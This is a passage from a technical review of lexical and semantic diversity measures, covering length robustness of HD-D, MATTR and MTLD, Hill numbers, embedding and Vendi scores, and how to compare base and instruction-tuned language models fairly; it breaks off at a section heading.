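| Alternating-token | 1 4 6 7 10 11 |

Random sampling can expose a bad formula such as Guiraud's $R$, but HD-D is bound to pass because it is defined as an average over random samples. Random sampling also destroys the word order that MATTR and MTLD depend on. Bestgen prefers alternating-token sampling because it keeps the words in order and covers the text evenly. This method also favors HD-D, since taking one word at random from each pair is nearly the same as taking half the words at random. The samples are also unlike natural text, because every other word is missing.

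### Averages can hide disagreement

Most studies compared the average score at each length and passed a measure if an analysis of variance found no statistically significant difference. Bestgen points out that failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. Averages can also stay level while individual texts move in opposite directions. He gives the example of MATTR in 188 learner essays:

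| Sampling method | 60 words | 80 words | 120 words | 240 words | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.7740 | 0.7744 | 0.7750 | 0.7753 | 0.67 |
| Random | 0.7803 | 0.7803 | 0.7802 | 0.7802 | 0.03 |

Individual essays' MATTR scores were more stable under random sampling than under parallel sampling, even though MATTR fails the random test and passes the parallel one by the usual standard. Under random sampling, each essay kept almost exactly the same score, so consistently that the analysis detected a drop of 0.0001 in the average. Under parallel sampling, many essays changed rank as the length changed.

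Bestgen therefore used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between texts rather than between versions of the same text. It equals 1 if every text keeps its score at every length. A common rule is that important decisions about individual scores require a coefficient of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95.

He applied all four sampling methods to ten measures in three collections of learners' English. The first was the 188 essays by students in Asia, which he cut to 240 words each. The second was 223 longer essays by French, German and Spanish speakers, which he cut to 400 words each. The third was spoken retellings of a clip from Chaplin's film *The Kid*, which led to the same conclusions as the essays.

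TTR, Guiraud's $R$, Herdan's $C$ and Maas's $a$ did extremely badly. HD-D, MATTR, MSTTR and MTLD almost always had coefficients above 0.90. HD-D did best by far, with coefficients of at least 0.9993 in both essay collections under every method except parallel sampling. MATTR did slightly better than MTLD.

One measure failed even though it uses samples of the same size for every text. Like HD-D, it averages the TTR of random 50-word samples, but it puts each word back before drawing the next. The same occurrence of a word can therefore be drawn twice, which happens more often in a short text and lowers its TTR. If a text never repeated a word, its expected TTR would be 0.90 at 240 words and 0.68 at 60. Simulations that estimate HD-D should draw without replacement.

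### The case for MATTR and MTLD

Other researchers rank HD-D lower. McCarthy and Jarvis, who had introduced it, reported in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010) that MTLD was the only index in their comparison that did not vary with text length. Covington describes MATTR as independent of text length and free of statistical assumptions. HD-D, by contrast, assumes that words picked from throughout a text represent it fairly.

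The strongest evidence against HD-D comes from speech. In *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices*, Kyle, Sung and colleagues (2023) scored 50- to 400-word sections of interviews with Japanese learners of English. HD-D correlated with section length at 0.505, while the correlations for MATTR and MTLD were negligible. They advise against using HD-D for such interviews. They also cite a study by Zenker and Kyle, who found MATTR the most stable of nine measures across 50- to 200-word sections of 4,542 learner essays.

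Both studies used parallel sampling, so Bestgen's objection applies to them. It may also explain why the correlation in speech was positive. Each interview included a picture description, a role play and a story. A 50-word section would mostly stay within one task and repeat its vocabulary, as in "cat cat dog dog", while a 400-word section would mix vocabulary from several tasks. HD-D would then rise with section length even though the speaker's range of words had not changed.

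A similar disagreement arose over an earlier test. McCarthy and Jarvis measured HD-D on the first 50 words of 141 texts and then on progressively longer samples, up to the first 200 words. Average HD-D dipped slightly and then drifted upwards. Bestgen repeated the test with his 188 essays and got the same average curve, but HD-D rose in some essays and fell in others. He concludes that vocabulary really does become more varied in some texts and less varied in others as they go on, and that a good measure should detect this.

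His argument does not fully justify using HD-D to compare models, because a short answer is not a random part of a long one and usually covers fewer subjects. If two models write answers of very different lengths, a difference in HD-D that does not appear in MATTR may come from the number of subjects covered.

### How short is too short

Koizumi and In'nami examined monologues by 38 speakers, in sections of 50 to 200 words. Kyle and colleagues report that none of the measures in that study was completely independent of length, though MTLD became stable at 100 words. In Kyle and colleagues' own, much larger study, MATTR and MTLD were stable from 50 words.

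Kyle and colleagues also divided their sections into five length bands, each spanning 65 words. Within a band, Maas's measure was stable from 120 words and HD-D from 190. These minimum lengths apply only to comparisons between texts of similar length. Maas's measure also correlated only weakly (0.146) with the learners' speaking scores, so it may remove real differences in vocabulary along with the effect of length.

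None of these tests used sections shorter than 50 words, so their results don't cover most of the creative answers that Klypa and Cherednichenko capped at 64 subword tokens.

Treffers-Daller and colleagues proposed the simpler solution of counting the types in a fixed-length extract from the middle of each text. Bestgen (2024), in *Back to basics in measuring lexical diversity*, rejects this as too simple. He also rejects their finding that this count separated proficiency levels slightly better than TTR or Guiraud's $R$. In extracts of equal length, the three measures differ only by a constant factor and must rank the texts identically.

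### Rankings that depend on the setting

Measures that reduce texts to a common size have a second length problem, because the chosen size can reverse a ranking, as it did for the invented texts A and B. To see how often this happens in real texts, Bestgen varied the sample or window size from 24 to 240 words in the shorter essays and from 40 to 400 in the longer ones. For MTLD, he varied the threshold from 0.66 to 0.75. The scores were bound to change, so he checked only whether the essays kept their relative positions.

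Even the best coefficients barely exceeded 0.90. For every measure, changing the setting reversed the order of some essays. HD-D was the least affected overall, followed by MATTR and MTLD. With MTLD, the most varied texts shifted the most.

These changes had a limited effect on the question that most researchers in this field ask, which is whether richer texts get better marks. The table gives the correlation between richness and quality ratings at the smallest and largest sizes:

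| Collection and size | HD-D | MATTR |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter essays, 24 words | 0.285 | 0.390 |
| Shorter essays, 240 words | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Longer essays, 40 words | 0.480 | 0.445 |
| Longer essays, 400 words | 0.511 | 0.471 |

For HD-D and MATTR, even the highest and lowest correlations in each collection did not differ to a statistically significant degree. For MTLD, they did in the shorter essays, where the correlation was 0.242 at a threshold of 0.70 and 0.320 at 0.75.

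A comparison between two models could be more sensitive to sample size than a correlation over 200 essays by different people, where changes of rank partly cancel out. If one model consistently overuses a few common words and the other consistently uses few rare ones, changing the sample size will shift the difference between their scores in the same direction across all answers, and the model that scores as richer at one sample size may score as poorer at another.

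Choosing the setting that gives the strongest result is risky too. Kyle and colleagues tried every MATTR window from 1 to 100 words and found that a window of 11 best predicted speaking scores, with a correlation of 0.504. The usual window of 50 did much worse. An 11-word window measures little beyond repetition within a sentence. Such repetition may be a good sign of a struggling speaker, but it is weak evidence of vocabulary size. The linguist Scott Jarvis has warned that a measure can predict proficiency well for reasons unrelated to diversity.

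### What readers perceive as diversity

Jarvis proposed treating lexical diversity as something readers perceive, and judging measures by how well they predict untrained readers' ratings. He divided diversity into several dimensions, and the list has varied over time. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) applies six of them to essays by people and by models. *Predicting perceptions of the lexical richness* (Vanhove, Bonvin and colleagues, 2019) leaves out abundance and includes the rarity of words, which Jarvis has also called specialness.

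| Dimension | Meaning | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Length of the text | Number of word tokens |
| Abundance | Number of different words | Number of types |
| Variety-repetition | How little the words repeat | MATTR or MTLD |
| Evenness | Whether types occur about equally often | Spread of the counts per type |
| Disparity | How much the words differ in form or meaning | Number of words that share a sense |
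| Dispersion | Whether repeats are far apart or close together | Repeats within the next 20 words |
| Specialness | How rare the words are in the language | Average frequency in a large corpus |

In Jarvis's studies, which Vanhove and colleagues summarize, groups of 11 to 21 language teachers and linguistics students rated the same 50 to 60 retellings of a story. The raters agreed closely. Jarvis also scrambled the words of the texts and showed that grammar and coherence had little influence on the ratings. Six measures, one for each dimension in his list at the time, explained about half of the variation in the first group's ratings.

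HD-D correlated more strongly with readers' ratings than the local measures did. According to Kyle and colleagues, its correlation with the ratings in one of Jarvis's studies was 0.669, compared with 0.577 for MATTR. In a later study of 615 essays, the correlations were 0.602 for HD-D, 0.505 for MTLD and 0.492 for MATTR. This is some evidence that readers notice repetition over more than 50 words, which would favour a global measure. It is not conclusive, because readers also rate longer texts higher, and this may raise HD-D's correlation if HD-D increases slightly with the length of continuous prose.

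Text length strongly affects how readers judge lexical diversity. Kyle, Crossley and Jarvis report in *Assessing the Validity of Lexical Diversity Indices Using Direct Judgements* (2021) that abundance predicted the ratings best, followed by volume and variety. Abundance and variety together explained 74% of the variation in ratings.

Vanhove and colleagues found much the same with 3,060 texts by children aged 8 to 10, in French, German and Portuguese. Half the texts in each language were shorter than about 40 words. Between 3 and 18 native speakers rated the richness of each text on a nine-point scale, without being given a definition. Length was the strongest of the six predictors in all three languages, and MTLD had a consistent but small effect. Guiraud's $R$ alone predicted the ratings almost as well as complex models built from more than a hundred measures.

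A formula that fails every test of length still agrees well with readers' ratings, because both rise with length. This is a reason not to choose a measure for comparing base and tuned models by its agreement with readers alone, since it could favour the model that writes more. Reporting answer length, the number of types and a length-controlled score separately keeps these effects apart.

### Inflected forms and lemmas

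Every score depends on what counts as a type. A lemma is the dictionary form of a word, so "walk", "walks" and "walked" are three forms of one lemma. "She walks. He walked. They walk." has a type-token ratio of 1.0 if we count forms and 0.67 if we count lemmas. A model that varies its tenses more would look richer if we count forms, even if it used no more vocabulary.

Kyle and colleagues counted lemmas, unlike Bestgen. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) also uses lemmas, on the grounds that they measure true lexical diversity more accurately. But counting lemmas requires further decisions, such as how to treat the Portuguese word *neste* ("in this"). Vanhove and colleagues mention that it combines a preposition and a determiner and could count as either, both or a word of its own.

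Jarvis and a colleague compared five definitions of a type, from spelled forms to word families, using 60 stories and ratings from 55 readers. MATTR and two versions of MTLD performed about equally well, but two of the definitions gave mixed results. Choosing between forms and lemmas matters less than using the same one for both models, though a result that holds only for forms or only for lemmas is probably about grammar.

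### From learners' essays to model answers

All these validity tests used texts written by people, mostly language learners and children. Language model researchers have largely adopted the usual settings. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) uses the standard MTLD threshold of 0.72, and so does *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, which cites previous work as the reason.

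Model output can be far more repetitive than a learner's essay. Base models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit. Versions of MTLD with a ten-word minimum give a score of about 10 both to a text that only repeats one word and to a text that only repeats a sentence of five different words. HD-D with $n = 42$ would be about 0.02 for the first text and 0.12 for the second.

A very varied 150-word answer may contain only one complete MTLD segment, so its score depends heavily on the leftover words.

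Unlike the essays and monologues in these collections, chatbot answers also contain headings, bullet points and code, which affect what a program counts as a word and where repetition occurs. People may also perceive richness differently in a chatbot's answer than in a child's story. The raters in the study by Vanhove and colleagues knew that children had written the texts.

Bestgen notes that all four sampling methods compare fragments, and discusses asking learners to write complete essays of different lengths on the same topic. This test has not been done, but it would be much easier with a model, which can write hundreds of answers to the same prompt at 100, 200 and 400 words. The requested length might change what the model writes about, but the test would at least compare complete texts.

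### The measures compared

HD-D has the best support as an overall score for answers of a few hundred words. MATTR is a useful check when answers differ greatly in length. Every measure in the table scores a single text, so none can detect repetition across separate answers.

| Measure | Robust to length? | Setting to choose | Minimum length | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTR, Guiraud's $R$, Herdan's $C$ | No | None | None makes unequal texts comparable | Whether one word or many account for the repetition |
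| Maas's $a$ | Disputed | None | About 120 words, for texts of similar length | The same, and perhaps real differences in vocabulary |
| Simpson's $\lambda$, Yule's $K$ | In random samples; less so in real prose | None | Not established | Most differences in rare words |
| HD-D | Yes in random samples; disputed for continuous text | Sample size, usually 42 | 42 words to compute; about 190 in one study of speech | Word order and the distance between repeats |
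| MSTTR | Mostly | Segment length, usually 50 | One full segment | Repetition across segments, and leftover words |
| MATTR | Yes, with small shifts between texts | Window, usually 50 | One full window | Repetition beyond the window; gives less weight to both ends |
| MTLD | Yes, with small shifts between texts | Threshold, usually 0.72 | 50 to 100 words | Repetition across segments; unreliable for very varied short texts |

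## How to measure variety across many answers

Suppose two models each answer the same prompt four times:

| Model A | Model B |
|---|---|
| rain falls rain falls | the old clock stopped |
| birds sing birds sing | the old clock stopped |
| dogs bark dogs bark | the old clock stopped |
| bells ring bells ring | the old clock stopped |

Averaging a richness score over the answers ranks model B above model A, although model B gave the same answer every time. Model B's mean type-token ratio (TTR) is 1.0, and model A's is 0.5. A more complex single-text measure would not help, because the average score of four identical texts is the score of one of them.

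The repetition shows up when we pool the answers and compare the pool with a typical answer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean TTR | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean types per answer | 2 | 4 |
| Types in the pool | 8 | 4 |
| Types in the pool divided by mean types per answer | 4 | 1 |

The last row gives the number of completely different answers that would produce the same pool.

### Within, between and total diversity

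Ecologists have the same problem when they survey a forest plot by plot. They distinguish the diversity within a plot (alpha), the difference between plots (beta) and the diversity of all plots together (gamma). Schaeffer and colleagues explain the distinction with two forests that have the same 50 species and the same number of trees. In one forest, every plot contains all 50 species. In the other, each plot contains a single species, which changes from plot to plot. Both forests have the same gamma, but alpha is higher in the first and beta is higher in the second.

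If answers are plots and words are species, alpha is the mean number of types per answer, gamma is the number of types in the pool, and beta is gamma divided by alpha. Schaeffer and colleagues instead treat each model as a plot, so their alpha is the per-prompt diversity of a single model and their beta is the difference between models. They measure both with Rao's quadratic entropy, the average distance between two randomly drawn answers. With this measure, alpha and beta add up to gamma instead of multiplying. For metaphors by 15 models on twelve topics, alpha averaged 0.191 and gamma 0.341, so a little over half of the total variation was within individual models.

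With real answers, a beta based on word counts stays well below the number of answers, because words like "the" and "of" appear in nearly all of them. It also depends on the number and length of the answers, so it is only comparable between sets that match in both.

### Hill numbers

A plain count of types or ideas gives a joke told once the same weight as a joke told 500 times. Hill numbers let the researcher choose how much weight rare categories get. If $p_i$ is the share of category $i$, the Hill number of order $q$ is

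$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

At $q = 1$ the formula has no direct value, but it approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy:

$$D_1 = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

*An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) explains that small values of $q$ emphasize rare species and large values emphasize dominant ones. $D_0$ is the number of categories. $D_2$ is $1/\sum p_i^2$, the inverse of Simpson's index for draws with replacement.

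Ecologists once had dozens of competing diversity indices. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) describes a growing consensus among ecologists around Hill numbers. A Hill number is an effective number, meaning the number of equally common categories that would be as diverse as the data being measured.

The metaphors about time show how much the order matters. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 617 settled on one comparison. These contained 11 different comparisons, but the river accounted for 85% of the answers:

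| Order | Effective number of comparisons |
|---|---|
| $q = 0$ | 11 |
| $q = 1$ | 1.9 |
| $q = 2$ | 1.4 |

An effective number close to two could mean two equally popular metaphors or, as here, one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore read it together with the share of the most common category. The effective number also depends on what counts as an answer. Most of the remaining responses listed several metaphors, and including every listed metaphor raised the effective number at $q = 1$ from 1.9 to 6.2.

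Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, chose $D_1$ over entropy because ratios between $D_1$ values are meaningful. A model that makes 200 equally common claims has twice the $D_1$ of a model that makes 100, but its entropy is higher by 0.69, the same difference as between 20 equally common claims and 10.

### Pools of different sizes

A set with more answers, or longer ones, contains more types and usually more ideas. Ecologists correct for differences in collection size by rarefaction, which calculates the expected number of species in a random sample of $n$ specimens, with the same $n$ for every collection. HD-D does the same calculation for word types, then divides by $n$. So one way to compare two sets of answers is to join each set into one text and apply HD-D.

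For the two invented models, HD-D with $n = 4$ is 0.90 for model A's pool and 0.73 for model B's, which reverses their ranking by mean TTR.

The usual sample of 42 words is too small for large pools. For example, a pool of 16 copies of an answer that consists of 100 different words has an HD-D of 0.83 at $n = 42$, which ordinary prose might also score, but 0.25 at $n = 400$. Sixteen answers with no repeated words would score 1.00 at both sizes. A sample close to the size of the smallest pool is much more sensitive to this kind of repetition across answers.

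Guo and colleagues get a similar correction by drawing 40,000 word sequences at random from each model's output.

Equal samples can still mislead when the categories are ideas. Wright and colleagues point out that a sample may contain nearly everything a repetitive model would say but only a fraction of what a varied one would, so the comparison understates the difference between them. They equalize coverage instead, which is the estimated share of a model's output that belongs to categories already in the sample. If $s$ categories occur once and $d$ occur twice among $n$ claims, coverage is

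$$1 - \frac{(n-1)\,s^2}{n\,\big((n-1)\,s + 2d\big)}.$$

Suppose we have 100 claims from each of two models. The first sample has 20 claims that occur once and 10 that occur twice, which gives a coverage of 0.80. The second has five that occur once and five that occur twice, which gives a coverage of 0.95. Wright and colleagues would shrink the second sample until its coverage fell to 0.80 before comparing Hill numbers.

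### Repeated words and phrases

Most measures of repetition across answers count n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. Distinct-1 is the type-token ratio (TTR) of the whole set, so it falls as the answers get longer.

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, tried to remove this effect with expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). They divide the number of types $V$ by the number expected if all $N$ tokens came at random from a vocabulary of $W$ equally likely tokens:

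$$\text{EAD} = \frac{V}{W\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{W}\right)^N\right]}.$$

Real words are far from equally likely, and EAD barely corrects for length when the pool is small compared with the vocabulary, as it is with a handful of answers to one prompt. With the 30,522-token vocabulary that Liu and colleagues used in a simulation, the expected number of types in a pool of 1,600 tokens is 1,559, so EAD is almost the same as distinct-1. If types grow according to Heaps' law with an exponent of 0.7, lengthening a pool from 800 to 3,200 tokens lowers distinct-1 by 34% and EAD by 31%.

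Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the diversity of replies from ten dialogue systems. The linear correlation with these ratings was 0.70 for EAD and 0.67 for distinct-1 on everyday conversations, and 0.60 and 0.56 on film subtitles. These are small improvements for a comparison of ten systems. On Twitter posts, EAD still fell as length increased, and Liu and colleagues advise checking for this before using EAD.

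Self-BLEU compares a model's answers in pairs using BLEU, a machine translation score that reflects how many of a text's n-grams also appear in a reference text. It scores each answer against the others and averages the results, so a higher value means less diversity. BLEU usually multiplies its scores for n-grams of one to four words, so two answers with no four-word sequence in common score zero. This can easily happen with two paraphrases of the same joke.

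Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, also use a self-repetition score that measures long shared phrases directly. For each four-word sequence in an answer, they count the other answers that contain it. They then add up these counts, take the logarithm of the sum plus one, and average over the answers. The score works well for stock phrases such as "The article also notes that", which appeared 41 times in 500 news summaries by a model called StableLM.

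Compression offers a faster method. The program gzip shortens a file by replacing a stretch of text that has already occurred with a pointer to the earlier occurrence. If $T$ is the text of all the answers joined together, then

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{size of } T}{\text{size of } T \text{ after compression}}.$$

A higher compression ratio means more repetition. The ratio reflects repeated phrases of any length, so it doesn't require choosing $n$. However, gzip searches back only 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,500 English words. It can't match a phrase in the first of 500 summaries with the same phrase in the last, although a very common phrase will recur within range. Repetition inside a single answer also raises the ratio, so the score combines diversity within answers and diversity between them.

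### Repeated grammar

Answers can share a sentence pattern without sharing words. To find such patterns, a program first replaces each word with a label for its part of speech. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) defines a template as a sequence of these labels that repeats at least a chosen number of times, and uses sequences of four to eight labels.

One of StableLM's templates was determiner, noun, verb, determiner, adjective, noun. Shaib and colleagues found it 84 times in the 500 summaries, in phrases such as "The article discusses the recent debate" and "The book provides a helpful guide". Compressing the part-of-speech labels instead of the words gives a single score for this kind of repetition.

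Guo and colleagues compare whole parse trees, which show how the words in a sentence depend on each other, and average the distance over all pairs of sentences. This can detect similarities that a short template would miss. All grammar scores ignore meaning, so sixteen versions of one joke would count as diverse if their sentence structures differed. The scores also depend on the task, since any summary of an article is likely to begin in one of a few ways.

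### Length and redundancy

Shaib and colleagues tested nine of these scores on summaries of 500 news articles by six instruction-tuned models. Most of the scores were closely related to how much each model wrote:

| Score | Strength of correlation with total words |
|---|---|
| Self-repetition | 0.90 |
| Compression ratio | 0.87 |
| HD-D | 0.86 |
| Compression ratio of parts of speech | 0.83 |
| Distinct n-grams, one to four words | 0.81 |
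| MATTR | 0.79 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.24 |

The correlation with length is surprising for HD-D and MATTR, because both use samples or windows of fixed size. With only six models, though, it may reflect which models wrote the longest summaries rather than a fault in the measures. StableLM wrote the most and also reused many phrases. The original news articles were over three times as long as StableLM's summaries but had a higher HD-D than any of the six models' summaries, so length alone cannot explain the low scores.

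Self-BLEU's weak correlation with length is limited evidence that length doesn't affect it, because its scores had little room to vary with anything. They ranged only from 0 to 0.047, since summaries of different articles rarely share long phrases. Self-BLEU may be more informative for repeated answers to one prompt.

To control for length more directly, Shaib and colleagues cut all summaries of an article to the length of the shortest one. Summaries from all six models still had higher compression ratios (2.29 to 2.96) than the human-written ones (2.19). On a second set of articles, summaries from two of the six models had slightly lower ratios than the human-written ones. Cutting texts this way removes any repetition near their ends, and adding another model can mean recalculating every score.

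Many of the scores were also redundant. The compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with all the other word-based scores except self-BLEU. Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting the compression ratios of words and of parts of speech, self-repetition, self-BLEU and text length. Self-BLEU is impractical for large collections, though, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of texts. They estimated that computing the pairwise scores for about 50,000 texts would take 48 to 800 hours.

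### Distances between meanings

The simplest measure of semantic diversity is the average distance between the sentence embeddings of two answers. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_K$, it is

$$\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left[1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\right].$$

The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Karouzos and colleagues use this measure for their main results on semantic diversity, with 16 answers per prompt.

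Embeddings reflect topic as well as ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. A pair of answers that shared an idea was more similar than a pair that didn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The influence of style is harder to isolate. Answers to different prompts were about as similar when the same model wrote them (0.111) as when two models did (0.109). A model's style therefore adds almost nothing to the similarity between answers on different topics, but it could still matter within a topic. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, an embedding measure of each model's diversity rose by 66%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant. Some of the increase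 in the embedding measure may have come from wording, although the new answers were also harder to classify.

### The Vendi Score

An average distance says little about how many groups the answers form. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed a measure that extends Hill numbers to items with degrees of similarity. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of answers, with 1 for each answer's similarity to itself. Dividing every entry by $K$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are never negative and add up to 1, so we can treat them as shares:

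$$\text{Vendi Score} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

If 16 answers fall into two groups of eight, with similarity 1 within each group and 0 between them, the table has two 8×8 blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere. Each block has a single non-zero eigenvalue of 8, which becomes 0.5 after division by 16. The entropy of two shares of 0.5 is $\ln 2$, so the score is $e^{\ln 2} = 2$.

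| Equal groups among 16 answers | Mean distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16 |

Going from eight groups to 16 doubles the Vendi Score but barely changes the mean distance.

With real embeddings, the Vendi Score is lower than the number of different ideas, because different ideas about one topic still have similar embeddings. If the similarity between different ideas is 0.7, two equally common ideas score 1.5 instead of 2, and 16 score only 3.9 instead of 16. Karouzos and colleagues report an average Vendi Score of about 3.4 for the Olmo 3 base model, whose answers had an average similarity of 0.68. The model could have had more than three or four ideas per prompt, so the score is useful for comparing models on the same prompts with the same embeddings, but not as a literal count of ideas.

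Schaeffer and colleagues use a related measure, effective rank, which applies the same formula after subtracting the average embedding. This removes what all the answers have in common, but the result no longer depends on how far apart the answers are. Time was the least diverse of their twelve topics when measured by the mean distance between answers from the same model, but it was one of the two most diverse by effective rank. Most answers were close to the metaphor of time as a river, but their small differences went in many directions.

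*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to the other Hill orders, so researchers can give more weight to rare or to common kinds of answer. Computing time is negligible for 16 answers but generally grows with the cube of the number of texts (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). Friedman and Dieng give a faster method for collections with many more texts than embedding dimensions.

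### Entailment and semantic entropy

"Rent control helps tenants" and "Rent control harms tenants" would probably have similar embeddings, since they share a topic and most of their words. A natural language inference (NLI) model is better suited to telling such pairs apart, because it classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

NLI diversity averages these judgments over pairs of answers. Following Stasaski and Hearst, Karouzos and colleagues interpret a score above 1.0 as more contradiction than entailment. This would fit a scale that gives each pair 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 2 for contradiction. Olmo 3 Think stayed above 1.0 on prompts about contested values, even though its embedding diversity had fallen sharply. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the contradictions came from a range of viewpoints or from incoherence. The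 measure can also miss variety between logically unrelated answers, such as stories about a shipwreck and a wedding, because all such pairs count as neutral.

Semantic entropy uses meaning to sort answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Sixteen answers grouped by meaning into sets of eight, four and four have a semantic entropy of 1.04. The exponential of that entropy is 2.8, which is the effective number of meanings, also called the Hill number of order 1.

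The result depends on how finely the grouping divides meanings. Wright and colleagues group individual claims rather than whole answers. A claim joins a group if it and at least one member entail each other. This can link claims in a chain whose first and last members mean different things, so Wright and colleagues break up the larger groups afterwards. For long answers, mutual entailment is often too strict, since two tellings of the same story will differ in some detail and count as separate meanings.

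Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, avoid this problem for stories by having a language model label eight attributes, including genre, location and the main character's name. They compute the entropy of each attribute and average the eight. Stories with the same plot but many different settings would then vary in one attribute and not in another. The method cannot detect repetition outside the chosen attributes, and it depends on the model labelling similar stories consistently.

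### Tests against human judgment

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) introduced the standard test of whether such scores measure form or content. They varied one aspect of diversity and checked how closely each score followed the change. The tasks were ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word prompt.

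In the decoding test, a language model wrote sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. In the content test, people wrote five responses as different as possible, then chose one and rephrased it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first set varies in meaning. In one rephrased set, the answers to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and three more versions of the same thing.

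The table gives the range of rank correlations over the three tasks. The human figures come from other people's ratings of each set's diversity.

| Measure | Correlation with temperature | Correlation with content diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| Sentence embedding distance | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

Distinct-n scores tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did, but they were much worse at separating different ideas from paraphrases. Embedding-based measures were better at detecting differences in content, though not as good as people. Tevet and Berant also built a harder set of examples in which distinct-n carried no information about content. On the Reddit replies in that set, human ratings correlated with content diversity at 0.70 and the best automatic measure at 0.60. The embedding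 models date from about 2019, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

Human judgments of diversity also have limits. Tevet and Berant found that raters gave low diversity ratings to low-quality sets of responses and had trouble judging more than ten responses at once. Raters did better when they rated a whole set than when they rated the similarity of each pair.

Nonsense causes the opposite error in automatic measures. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) compared twelve measures with GPT-4o's judgments of which of two sentence sets was more diverse. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators about 81% of the time on a sample of these choices. For sensible sentences by GPT-4-turbo, a version of self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o in 74% of cases and an embedding-based Vendi Score in 80%. For sets that included nonsense and sentences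 with their words shuffled, self-BLEU's agreement fell to 28%, far worse than guessing, while the Vendi Score's was 81%.

Embeddings do not remove the problem entirely. The low-quality sets had higher average diversity scores than the good ones on all twelve measures. Digressions and garbled sentences can therefore raise a base model's score.

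## How to set up a fair comparison between a base model and a tuned one

Garbled text is one of several reasons a base model can score as more or less varied than it really is. Tuned models also tend to write longer answers, take prompts in a different format and come with different recommended settings. A fair comparison holds these factors constant where possible and measures the effect of the rest.

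### Pair each tuned model with its own base

A fair comparison uses a tuned model and the exact base model it came from. Otherwise, differences in size or pretraining data could be mistaken for effects of tuning. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), Shypula, Li and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with the Tülu 3 models that the Allen Institute for AI built on it. They did not compare the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 with Meta's preference-tuned Llama 3.1, because the two developers' training pipelines differ.

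A fair comparison also has to account for the checkpoint where tuning started. According to Karouzos and colleagues, instruction tuning for the chat version of Olmo 3 began from an already tuned checkpoint of the reasoning version. Comparing the chat version with the base model therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of instruction tuning.

Some base models already resemble tuned ones. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) estimated the effective number of choices per token on maths problems. Tuning lowered it by 75% for Gemma-3-12B and 51% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 4% for Qwen3-8B, whose base model had just 1.23 effective choices. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) also found the smallest gap between base and tuned models in the Qwen family. One possible reason is that some developers include question-and-answer text late in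 pretraining. An average over several families would hide these differences, so it is better to report each pair separately.

### Choose prompts that both models can answer

A base model continues a document, so it may follow "Write a story about a lighthouse" with a list of other writing exercises. Cheng and colleagues found that base models often briefly continued a story prompt instead of writing the story, a behavior they call a completion trap.

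The simplest way to prompt a base model is with text whose natural continuation is the answer, such as "The following is a short story about a lighthouse keeper." Another is to put a few worked examples before the question, but the examples can change the result. On story prompts, Shypula and colleagues measured the quality-adjusted diversity of the Llama 3.1 8B base model at 9.9 out of 100 with no examples, 6.3 with two examples, and 11.8 with two examples that included reasoning. It is therefore worth checking that the conclusion holds under at least two prompt designs.

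### Separate the effect of the chat format

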